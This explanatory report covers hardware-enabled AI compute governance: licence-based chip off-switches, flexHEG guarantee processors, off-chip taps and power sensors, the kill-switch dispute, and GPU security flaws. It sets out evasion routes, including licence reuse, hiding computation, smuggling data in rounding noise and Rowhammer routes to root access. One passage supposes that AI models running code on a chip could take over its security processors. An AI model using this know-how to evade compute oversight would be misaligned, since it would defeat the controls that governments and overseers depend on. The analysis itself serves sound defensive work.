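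Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip so that they don't all share a weakness. One kind avoids random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is working properly. It builds each nonce from the block's identity number and a count of the licences used so far. The block keeps this count by programming one antifuse (a connection that closes once and can't reopen) per licence, so daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. But programming them takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who disabled that supply might stop the count from advancing and reuse a licence.

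Another kind of block replaces public-key signatures with secret keys that it shares with the authorising body, in case quantum computers become able to break the signatures. This brings back the problem of protecting secrets on the chip.

The most unusual kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authorising body a copy. The nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to anyone who sees it, so after 100 licences, enough for at least five years of monthly renewals, an attacker could know 5,000 bits, or half the total. For a typical nonce, the attacker would still have to guess 25 bits, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. Petrie calculates that this would take about a year with a one-second delay per guess.

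That estimate holds only if the attacker cannot replace the nonce. If the block lets its owner discard a nonce and request another, some nonces will select mostly bits the attacker already knows. An attacker who makes one guess per fresh nonce gets each bit right with probability 3/4 (half the bits are known, and a guess at an unknown one is right half the time), so a whole guess succeeds with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one second per attempt, the attack takes about three weeks on average. A larger secret or a limit on new nonces would fix the problem, but these backup designs need as much scrutiny as the main one.

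### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

An off-switch controls only whether a chip runs, whereas FlexHEG is meant to prove what the chip has done and, optionally, to enforce rules about it. David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, devised the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2024) developed it into a first design, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) revised its aims.

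The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read, encrypt or block what goes in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory. If sensors detect someone breaking in, a circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the guarantee processor uses to sign its claims. The circuit can also disable the accelerator permanently, for example by blowing many tiny fuses. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

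Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor on the main data path an interlock. Because all data must pass through it, the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box and doesn't have to rely on the chip's own firmware, but it must keep up with the traffic. They estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with other GPUs would need the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all its memory traffic would need about 11 per cent, and encrypting the much slower connection to the host and wider network about 0.5 per cent. Ansari writes that the published literature has not addressed how such a processor would affect performance. Petrie and Aarne's estimates partly fill that gap, but they cover only encryption and not the added delay.

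Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside developer to add an interlock, since data-centre operators can already replace the card with one from another manufacturer. But GPUs in the same rack exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card, so an interlock there could not monitor all their traffic. It could also read the GPUs' memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings.

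### What a flexHEG could verify

The guarantee processor's basic output is a signed receipt that records what data a chip processed and how. Other guarantee processors can combine receipts into a short claim, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the details. Petrie and colleagues list many possible claims, including where a chip is, which datasets a developer used, and whether a particular safety test was run on a particular model. If receipts account for all of a data centre's capacity, they can also show that no large training run took place there.

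Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is counting the total computation used in training. A single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and sends the list with the data. When an interlock receives a list, it keeps the higher figure for each chip. A list for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips exchange.

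A developer could still try to hide computation by training a model up to the limit, exporting it, and bringing it back later as ordinary data. The interlock can require proof that an auditor has inspected incoming data, or that the data is at least some months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take ten stages and about two and a half years.

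The count also depends on knowing which operations the accelerator actually performed. Petrie and Aarne want developers to declare each operation, and the guarantee processor to repeat a random sample and compare the results. They suggest making this processor about as powerful as one of the 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip, so it could recheck roughly one operation in 192. A single false result would almost certainly go undetected, but a developer who falsified 1,000 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of avoiding detection, provided they could not predict the sample. Sampling is suitable here because hiding a large training run would take many false declarations.

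On-chip checks cannot detect some kinds of misuse. Petrie and colleagues point out that a program that searches for security flaws looks the same whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train several models separately, each within the limit, and combine them into one system afterwards.

### Approval by several governments

The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if enough members of a fixed group have signed it. If governments formed that group, no single government could rewrite the rules. Licences can work the same way, so that a very large training run needs the consent of a majority of the governments.

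If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* governments, any *k* of them can impose a rule on the rest, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. If five of seven signatures are required, for example, three governments can block an update, even one that repairs a security flaw. If chips also had to install an update every three months or stop working, as Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024, those three governments could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

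The designers' remedy is a permanent set of basic rules that a chip can always return to, perhaps one that lets it work only in small clusters. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if someone finds a flaw in the basic version, nobody can force owners to install a fix.

### What the enclosure has to withstand

Much of flexHEG's security depends on the enclosure, because the guarantee processor holds a private key and someone who extracted it could sign false claims. Manufacturers have sold enclosures for small cryptographic processors for decades. A typical one has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and sensors detect the change in electrical resistance or capacitance if the mesh is cut. A battery keeps the sensors running when the main power is off. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard and no public report of anyone breaking them,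 although researchers broke an older IBM device.

A key computed from the enclosure's physical properties could remove the need for a battery, since cutting the wall would change the key. O'Gara and colleagues favour exploring this because it also protects the chip while it is switched off. But computing the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. If the key only unlocks firmware the chip needs, an attacker could bypass it by getting a copy of that firmware from one disloyal employee.

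AI accelerators are much harder to enclose than small cryptographic processors. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which must escape through a wall designed to prevent entry. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that even a solid copper wall two centimetres thick would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. They also considered metal foam that lets air through, and a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

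Chips also break down. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Technicians can't easily repair a chip in a box that destroys its contents when opened. Sealing many chips together with some spares would help, but an attacker who defeated one enclosure would then get several chips.

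The designers have become less confident that enclosures can withstand the strongest attackers. In 2024 they said it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best ones. A year later Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Petrie and colleagues remain confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support simpler rules. Physical protection might at first mean locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. They also think early versions probably can't achieve Dalrymple's original vision, in which chips enforce agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. That would require near-perfect hardware and software. Without it, inspectors have to visit the chips and need a register of where they are.

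### Many small blocks or one strong wall

An attacker who gets through a flexHEG enclosure without setting off its sensors only has to take over one guarantee processor to control the checks. An attacker who opens a chip with embedded off-switches must still defeat thousands of circuits, but can keep trying indefinitely. Ansari considers the single point of failure the main weakness of the enclosure and the exposed circuits the main weakness of the embedded off-switches. He prefers the enclosure for verifying international agreements because designers can concentrate their protections in one place.

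That preference makes sense for verification, where the chip has to keep a signing key secret. The argument for many blocks is stronger when the aim is only to stop unlicensed use, because the main off-switch has no secret to protect and an attacker who defeats some of the blocks gains little if enough of the chip stays disabled. The blocks are also already in the chip when it leaves the factory, whereas smugglers could divert accelerators before anyone attaches a separate guarantee processor, unless the accelerators can't run without one. The two approaches are compatible, and Petrie lists enclosures among the defences for his own blocks.

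Neither shutdown nor verification circuits help with the millions of chips already sold unless they can be retrofitted, and only flexHEG offers a way to do that. Petrie and Aarne estimate that circuits built into new accelerators would take one to four years to reach all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitted flexHEG components could be ready in two to four years if the components fit easily into existing data centres, but they call the ease of fitting them the main uncertainty.

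## The case against relying on the chip itself

Some researchers want separate verification equipment even for new chips, because they think the accelerator is the wrong place for the security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that hardware security is hardest to achieve when one chip both runs the work and verifies it. They would put much of the checking in other devices.

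Nvidia and, for their own reasons, Chinese regulators object that a remote shutdown mechanism gives power to whoever controls it, and that may not be the party its designers intended.

### One chip with two jobs

Baker and colleagues consider how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. If the evidence comes from the accelerators themselves, the security features have to be built into the same silicon as the arithmetic units, by the same supplier and on the same schedule. Strengthening those features can mean delaying the chip, slowing it down or changing who makes it, which all go against the manufacturer's commercial interests. Manufacturers also usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after sale. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

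Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about current chips mostly because of what happened to similar features elsewhere. One hardware security expert told them that whenever researchers got hold of a hardware security module (a chip, or part of one, that does only security work), they broke it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some features have become harder to break, though. Bypassing signed boot on iPhones was common in the early and mid-2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date.

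The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia had no bug bounty programme when they wrote. A scarcity of published attacks on an AI accelerator is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

Several of the experts recommended dedicated security modules. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs lack one and use the broader-purpose GPU System Processor instead. This description may be too simple, since Gu and colleagues found several security controllers on the H100. But outsiders can't easily tell how well each is isolated from the rest of the chip.

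Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, are more hopeful about existing chips. They call today's confidential computing features extremely useful for verification but have doubts about new on-chip functions. These would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips and might need the active help of both Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a government could not be sure what else the new circuits did.

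The disagreement about existing chips is smaller than it looks. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors examine all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that the owner can't attack a chip unobserved. Baker and colleagues accept that current features might prove secure enough. They value the on-chip approach because only the chip has direct access to its own code and data, and they would make it one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two of the others use separate devices, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

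### Watching the traffic between chips

A network tap reads the data passing between chips or servers and records a random sample. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared job should have produced. The verifier can also rerun random pieces of the declared job on trusted chips and check whether the results roughly match. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is closely related to the network tap.

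A developer won't want a rival government to read its traffic. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. As data crosses the network, the tap computes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them, and sends it to the verifier.
2. Later, the developer sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
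3. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier commitments, run the verifier's secret tests on them and report only the result. They then delete the data.

The volume of traffic limits where a tap can go. Training and large-scale inference (running a trained model) use pods, groups of dozens or hundreds of accelerators that exchange data constantly. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record everything inside a pod, so they would enclose the pod and tap the traffic that enters and leaves it. Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between accelerators would mean redesigning proprietary parts, some of which come in the same package as the accelerator.

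Encryption is another problem, because a tap on encrypted traffic is useless unless the developer shares the key. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs strengthen the on-chip approach but make taps inside a server harder to use. Harack and colleagues suggest giving each job its own network key, which the developer could later reveal inside the neutral data centre without exposing the chip's permanent keys.

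A developer might smuggle data past even a tap that reads everything at the boundary by hiding it in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like ordinary rounding noise.

### Measuring power from outside

Sensors can also measure a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier estimates the chips' total work from these readings and compares it with the developer's declared total. The comparison is never exact. If the uncertainty were 5 per cent in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the developer could hide the work of 5,000 of them. Baker and colleagues therefore think off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work, probably in the early years of a verification scheme.

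Power draw is usually seen in hardware security as a leak that helps an attacker, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used it to help the verifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to sense the magnetic field of the current flowing to the chip, and took about 10 million readings a second.

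The study used 930 five-second recordings of genuine workloads: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other activity, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. The AI recordings covered 17 language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. A classifier first separated AI work from other activity, then separated training from inference. Its accuracy was 97 per cent on models absent from its training data, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training".

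Training is recognisable because each step has three phases. The chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the first phase. The update is expected to be limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power, leaving a distinctive dip in the recording.

The GPU's built-in power readings reach the verifier through programs the operator controls, so the operator could replay old readings from a permitted job. Software can't falsify the external probe's readings, so the operator would have to change the computation itself to alter them. Disguising the workload this way can still lower the detection rate in some cases.

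The 97 per cent figure comes from one chip, and nobody has shown that the same classifier works on others. The inference recordings covered only the processing of a prompt, not the word-by-word generation that takes up much of a chatbot's time. At an error rate of 3 per cent, one reading from each of 10,000 chips would produce about 300 wrong labels, and repeated readings would help only if the errors varied from one reading to the next. The label also does not indicate the size of a training run or whose model it is.

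Gargiulo and Kulp write that a verifier can read this signal without the operator's cooperation, which is true of the operator's software. But someone still needs access to the building to reach the monitored chip, attach the probe and protect it from tampering, and the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

A probe installed for verification could also be used for spying. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can carry data out of a GPU even in confidential computing mode. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe samples about 10,000 times as fast. They found that slower sampling works almost as well, with about 95 per cent accuracy at 38,000 readings a second, but that is still 38 times the rate Harack and colleagues warn about. It would be safer to analyse the readings inside a protected system and release only the conclusions, as Harack and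 colleagues recommend for sensitive sensor data.

### Inspections and their costs

None of these devices travels with a smuggled chip. Baker and colleagues would deal with missing chips by tracking them from the factory to their destruction, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one gap is:

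1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million chips, so *f* is 1 per cent. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the register is complete and the owner cannot present a substitute for a missing chip, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to fake. Chips already sold without such tracking are harder to check, though inspectors might be able to locate many of them.

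Harack and colleagues propose checking declared data centres with methods borrowed from nuclear arms control. Inspectors would first confirm that the building contains only the declared equipment, connected as declared. Cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors would then monitor for tampering without revealing what the chips compute. Inspectors would return for random checks, and perhaps whenever an operator replaced a failed accelerator inside a sealed pod. Accelerators fail often enough that these replacement visits could become a large part of the cost.

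The equipment is another large cost. Baker and colleagues think every data-centre accelerator may need its own sensor or tap to keep margins of error small. That would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The devices could also conceal functions for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, they suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, scan the devices and take some apart. Keeping the devices off the internet would also stop a verifier from sending a hostile command to many of them at once.

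Harack and colleagues say that off-chip hardware might take as little as several months of focused effort, but they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time involved in the network version. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years for retrofitted flexHEG components seems a safer basis for planning.

Separate devices can also have security flaws, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security hardware has a poor record too. But designers of separate devices can put security ahead of speed, and a government that finds a flaw can replace a sensor without scrapping a $30,000 accelerator.

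### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI accelerator the company was selling in China. As Fortune (2025) reported, the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

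Within a week Nvidia published a longer argument, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

Reber mainly argues that good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring a system down, while a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure. Hackers or a hostile government could seize the switch, and the chip's owner could not remove it. He compares it to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake.

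His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with a scheme that kept decryption keys available to the authorities. Researchers found flaws in it, and it made users distrust the systems that contained it.

The argument works well against a shutdown command, because a stolen signing key or a bug in the circuit that receives the command could affect every chip of that design. It also applies to licences, since an attacker who cut off the supply of licences would eventually stop the chips. Petrie's backups and longer licences make such an attack harder, but the chips still depend on one authority.

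However, Nvidia's customers already depend on a single company, because Nvidia holds the keys that sign its firmware. A thief with those keys could sign firmware that disables the chips, but would still have to get it onto the owner's machines. A shutdown function adds most to this risk when an order can reach chips without any action by the owner. Nvidia's post also lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its GPUs, but the main proposals are for AI accelerators in data centres. A rule limited to those accelerators would not affect most of that equipment.

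The chip industry's objection to the Chip Security Act is less specific. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that hurried legislation could undermine global trust in American chips. This concern applies to location checks as well as shutdown. Trust could suffer even if no one ever exploits a flaw, because customers who merely suspect one might choose another supplier.

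### Why Chinese regulators object

In the H20 episode, American proposals were enough to prompt such suspicion. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that serious security issues had come to light, and reports that it invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. None of this is evidence that an H20 contains a kill switch.

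Nvidia mainly warns that unauthorised people could seize a kill switch. A Chinese owner also has reason to fear the authorised user, the American government. Better cryptography makes that problem worse, because it leaves the owner less able to stop the chip from carrying out American commands.

Customers can't confirm Nvidia's denial either, because examining a finished chip completely would make it unusable. This is one of the strongest arguments for using separate verification devices between rival states. Both sides can help design them, build them with older manufacturing processes that are easier to inspect, and leave out any connection that could turn the accelerator off.

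### Location checks without a shutdown path

Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can be located without giving anyone the ability to shut it down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the check would run separately from the customer's work and could not read it. The exporting company would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if it found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

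This argument counts against the claim that every location check is a kill switch. It also weakens the comparison with the Clipper Chip, which was designed to give the government access to private messages and needed new hardware. A location check that times a chip's reply reveals no messages and can use software on existing chips.

The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's statement that software features "controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional", which comes just before the quoted words. A location check required by law is not optional, and neither is Fleet Intelligence for the overseas cloud providers that Nvidia now requires to use it. Nvidia's distinction between helpful software and unacceptable controls has therefore become harder to maintain, but the Action Fund can't claim that a mandatory check counts as helpful software under that distinction.

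Whether locating a chip stays separate from stopping it also depends on future decisions. IAPS's proposed region lock would combine the two functions, and a later firmware update could add such a lock if the owner installed it. Customers who worry about this need an assurance that today's software has no shutdown command, a rule that keeps the functions separate, and a way to inspect each update.

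### Splitting the authority to stop a chip

If a government does want enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any action. A thief would then need more than one signing key, and no single official or government could stop the chips. This answers much of Nvidia's complaint about a single point of failure, but only for the keys. An attacker may not need any keys if the circuit that checks the signatures has a bug.

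Splitting authority over a stop command protects chip owners, because nobody can send the command until enough parties agree. But if chips need signed licences to keep running, or compulsory updates as in flexHEG, a few parties can stop them by refusing to sign.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that avoids a foreign veto. The country that owns the chips would approve its own licence requests, using a small set of those chips that the other side knows about. The verifier would monitor all communication with the approving chips, so it would learn about every licence but could not refuse one. Sabotage of these chips could still cut off the supply of licences, so the owner would keep backups in highly secure places. The arrangement would meet much of the Chinese objection, but the other side could no longer stop a violator and would have to respond with sanctions or by withdrawing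 from the agreement.

### What independent security experts add

Most participants in this dispute have something at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, the Action Fund campaigns for the bill, and Beijing is competing with Washington over technology. The hardware security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed are more independent, although the paper does not name them. Their remarks support parts of both cases.

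The interviewees' doubts about existing products support both Nvidia's warning that someone could take over a shutdown path and the argument for separate devices. One said it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. But the interviewees also recommended dedicated security modules, which supports the case for building better circuits into the chip. Another described a laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because such designs are easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix the flaws it finds. By that standard, a published design that outsiders have attacked deserves more trust than a secret one, whether it is part of the accelerator or a separate device.

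## Can programs on the chip take control of its security processors?

Some adversaries can only run programs on the chip, such as tenants, developers on someone else's cluster, or AI models. If one of their programs could take over a security processor, it might falsify location replies, usage reports or licence checks from inside the chip, and the same program might work on thousands of chips. Nvidia keeps the H100's security firmware closed, so outsiders cannot study it as they would an open-source design.

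Researchers have used ordinary GPU programs to take control of the GPU's memory, and then of the host computer, on some of Nvidia's workstation cards. These attacks did not take control of a security processor, and the researchers did not test them on an H100.

### The FSP, the GSP and SEC2

The best public account of the H100's security processors is by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who inferred some of the details from Nvidia's patents.

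The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) before that firmware can run.

The GSP sets up the chip's hardware, allocates its resources and, in confidential computing mode, establishes encryption keys with the customer's software. It takes commands only from the kernel-mode driver, the part of Nvidia's driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges. An ordinary program can reach the GSP only through that driver.

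SEC2 appears to switch on confidential computing mode and sign attestation reports. It also decrypts incoming data, checks signed commands and wipes memory before reuse. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the device identity key, a unique secret stored in the chip's fuses. That key certifies the attestation key, so an attacker who controlled SEC2 could probably impersonate the chip.

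According to an Nvidia engineer on a company forum, boards that have a separate security microcontroller start it first, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Nvidia's accounts of what each one does are less consistent. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia assigned attestation to the FSP, but the patents assign it to SEC2. The driver's code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell chips.

Gu and colleagues think it doesn't matter for security whether the FSP or SEC2 does this work, since a customer has to trust both. It could matter to a regulator, because SEC2 is more exposed to ordinary software. The driver library that runs inside a user's program can open its own channels to SEC2. In confidential computing mode, SEC2 can check that commands carry a valid authentication code. This keeps out the machine's operator but not the user, whose library holds the session key that produces the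 code. SEC2 therefore holds the most valuable key while also accepting messages from user software, and its safety depends on how carefully its firmware handles them.

### The register firewall

Software configures a GPU and reads its status through registers, small storage locations that the host can address directly. In normal operation, an administrator on the host can read and change many of them. Confidential computing mode turns on a firewall that stops the host from accessing most registers and the protected part of the GPU's memory.

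Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every position in the H100's 16-megabyte register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. With protection off, about 333,000 positions (7.94 per cent) returned a nonzero value. With protection on, the number fell to 1,042 (0.02 per cent), while another 0.19 per cent of positions returned errors and the rest returned zero.

The firewall clearly hides a lot, but Nvidia does not document most registers, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the remaining 1,042 do. Some have to stay visible so that the operator can manage the card. A zero could mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists there. The scan only read values, and it ran from the host, so it does not show whether the host could change any of them or what a program on the GPU's compute units could reach.

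### What the remaining leaks reveal

The driver and the GSP exchange messages through host memory that the operator can read. In confidential computing mode they encrypt the contents of each message but not its header. Gu and colleagues intercepted these messages and decoded them with a list of 1,588 command types from Nvidia's development kit. They found that the headers show when a command is active and how long it is, and that the length of a long command can identify its type with high accuracy. An operator might also make the chip skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the headers.

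None of this lets the operator read a message or write a new one, since both require the session key. But it would matter if a governance function depended on a message arriving exactly once, such as an instruction to add to a usage count.

Gu and colleagues found that large and small transfers take different amounts of time, but this difference reveals even less. Across 4,394 transfers, timing distinguished those of 4,096 bytes from those of 8 to 256 bytes, but barely distinguished the smaller ones from one another. To recover the attestation key, an attacker would need a leak from the signing operation itself, which these measurements did not cover.

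SEC2's command queue is partly exposed too. An operator could try to direct SEC2 to a false list of commands, but SEC2 should reject any commands that lack a valid authentication code. The signals SEC2 sends when it finishes a job are not authenticated, so an operator could forge one to make it look as if the chip had finished wiping its memory. A regulator who wants proof that a chip has deleted a model would therefore need a signed report.

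### Confidential computing protects the wrong party

Nvidia designed its confidential computing mode to treat the host as hostile and to trust the customer's virtual machine, a separate operating system that the customer controls on the shared server. The virtual machine runs the GPU driver, negotiates the session keys and has full control over the GPU's configuration.

A regulator has to assume that the customer may be the attacker. Encryption then hides the attacker's commands from the operator but doesn't protect the GSP from them. On an ordinary shared server, a tenant's requests pass through a driver that the operator controls. In confidential computing mode, the tenant controls the driver and could replace it with a hostile version that sends the GSP any commands the tenant chooses. A regulator could require proof of what software the virtual machine runs, which modern server processors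 can provide, but would then have to approve that software.

More simply, the operator can leave the mode off, which also keeps the register firewall off. The setting takes effect when the GPU resets. A governance function that relied on the firewall would need regular attestations that the mode was on, and would have to treat a missing attestation as a violation.

Even when it is on, the mode does not promise availability, so it cannot make sure that a shutdown command arrives.

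Because the two purposes differ, results about one do not directly apply to the other. An attack that steals a customer's data breaks confidential computing but may leave a location check intact. The mode could also work exactly as Nvidia promises and still let a customer tamper with a usage meter.

### Memory corruption from ordinary GPU code

Rowhammer is the best-known fault attack that needs no laboratory. A program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The program does not need permission to access the neighbouring rows.

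*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this effect on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. The attacker could run ordinary GPU code but had no administrator rights, and the card's error correction was off.

The attack targeted the page tables, which record the physical memory each program may use. The GPU stores these tables in the same memory as users' data. A bit flip in the attacker's own page table let the attacker's program rewrite that table, and so read and write the memory of other programs on the GPU.

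Lin and colleagues used this access to steal a private key from an Nvidia cryptography library while another program was using the key. They succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The models' stored weights did not change, so a monitor that checks only the weights, as *BARE-AI* proposes, would not have detected the change.

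The third result was full administrator (root) access on the host. Servers can use a component called an IOMMU to limit which parts of host memory a device may access. The attack worked even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU has legitimate access to some memory it shares with the driver. The GSP normally writes messages for the driver there. The attacker's program overwrote one of these messages, and the driver acted on the altered message without checking it properly. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without proper checks.

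The attacker therefore forged a message from the GSP without controlling it. An attacker could also forge an unsigned usage report that passed through the same memory. A signed report would be much safer, because the driver's mistake does not reveal the signing key.

A chip owner already has root access, but a tenant or an AI model that gains it can replace the driver, block messages and attack the GSP directly. A governance design for such a card can't assume that someone who starts out only running code will remain limited to that.

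### Error correction and GPUThor

In July 2025, Nvidia had advised owners to turn on error correction to protect against Rowhammer. On the A6000, this stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the card correct one wrong bit in the group and detect two. Three wrong bits can look the same as a single wrong bit elsewhere, in which case the card flips a fourth bit and continues with bad data. Error correction uses about 6 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent, which gives owners a reason to leave it off.

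Earlier attacks flipped too few bits to defeat error correction. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on GPUBreach, found a much stronger memory access pattern. With error correction off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 45 in the GPUBreach work. Gaining control of that card's memory took about a minute, down from almost 22 hours with an older method.

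They then turned error correction on. Over several days of testing on four banks (sections) of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that the card could detect but not correct, and one that it missed. The four banks hold about half a gigabyte, or 1 per cent of the card's memory, so a longer search would probably find more errors of both kinds.

Detected errors crashed the card about once an hour, and each crash stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. A usage meter would therefore have to save its count before a reset as well as before a power cut.

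Both kinds of error also led to root access on the host. After a detected error, GPU programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted page table. This route worked only with the IOMMU off. With the single undetected error, the program did not crash, and the earlier GPUBreach method gave root access even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable errors took four days, and gaining control of memory in the final stage took under two minutes.

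The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on four card models with error correction on. The GPUThor paper shows this only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let the researchers turn error correction on.

Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, Nvidia now recommends using error correction together with an IOMMU, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. It also recommends data-centre products where security matters more, and warns against relying on error correction alone. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the attack that uses detected errors, but the attack that uses the undetected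 error got past the IOMMU. A driver that checked the GPU's messages could close this route to the host, though bits would still flip in the GPU's memory.

These attacks cause many errors that the card corrects and counts, so an administrator could notice a sudden rise. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The counter would help detect tampering by a tenant, but a regulator could not rely on it to detect tampering by an owner who reads the counter and reports the result.

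### Which memory is affected

Most of the cards in these experiments use GDDR6 memory, which sits in separate chips around the processor. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the processor's package. The table shows what Lin and colleagues found with error correction off or in the card's standard configuration.

| GPU | Memory | Bit flips from GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
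| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes, about 73,000 to 378,000 per gigabyte |
| RTX 3080 Mobile and A10 | GDDR6 | None found |
| RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4 and L40 | GDDR6 | None found |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None found |
| A30 | HBM2 | None found |
| H100 | HBM | Not tested |

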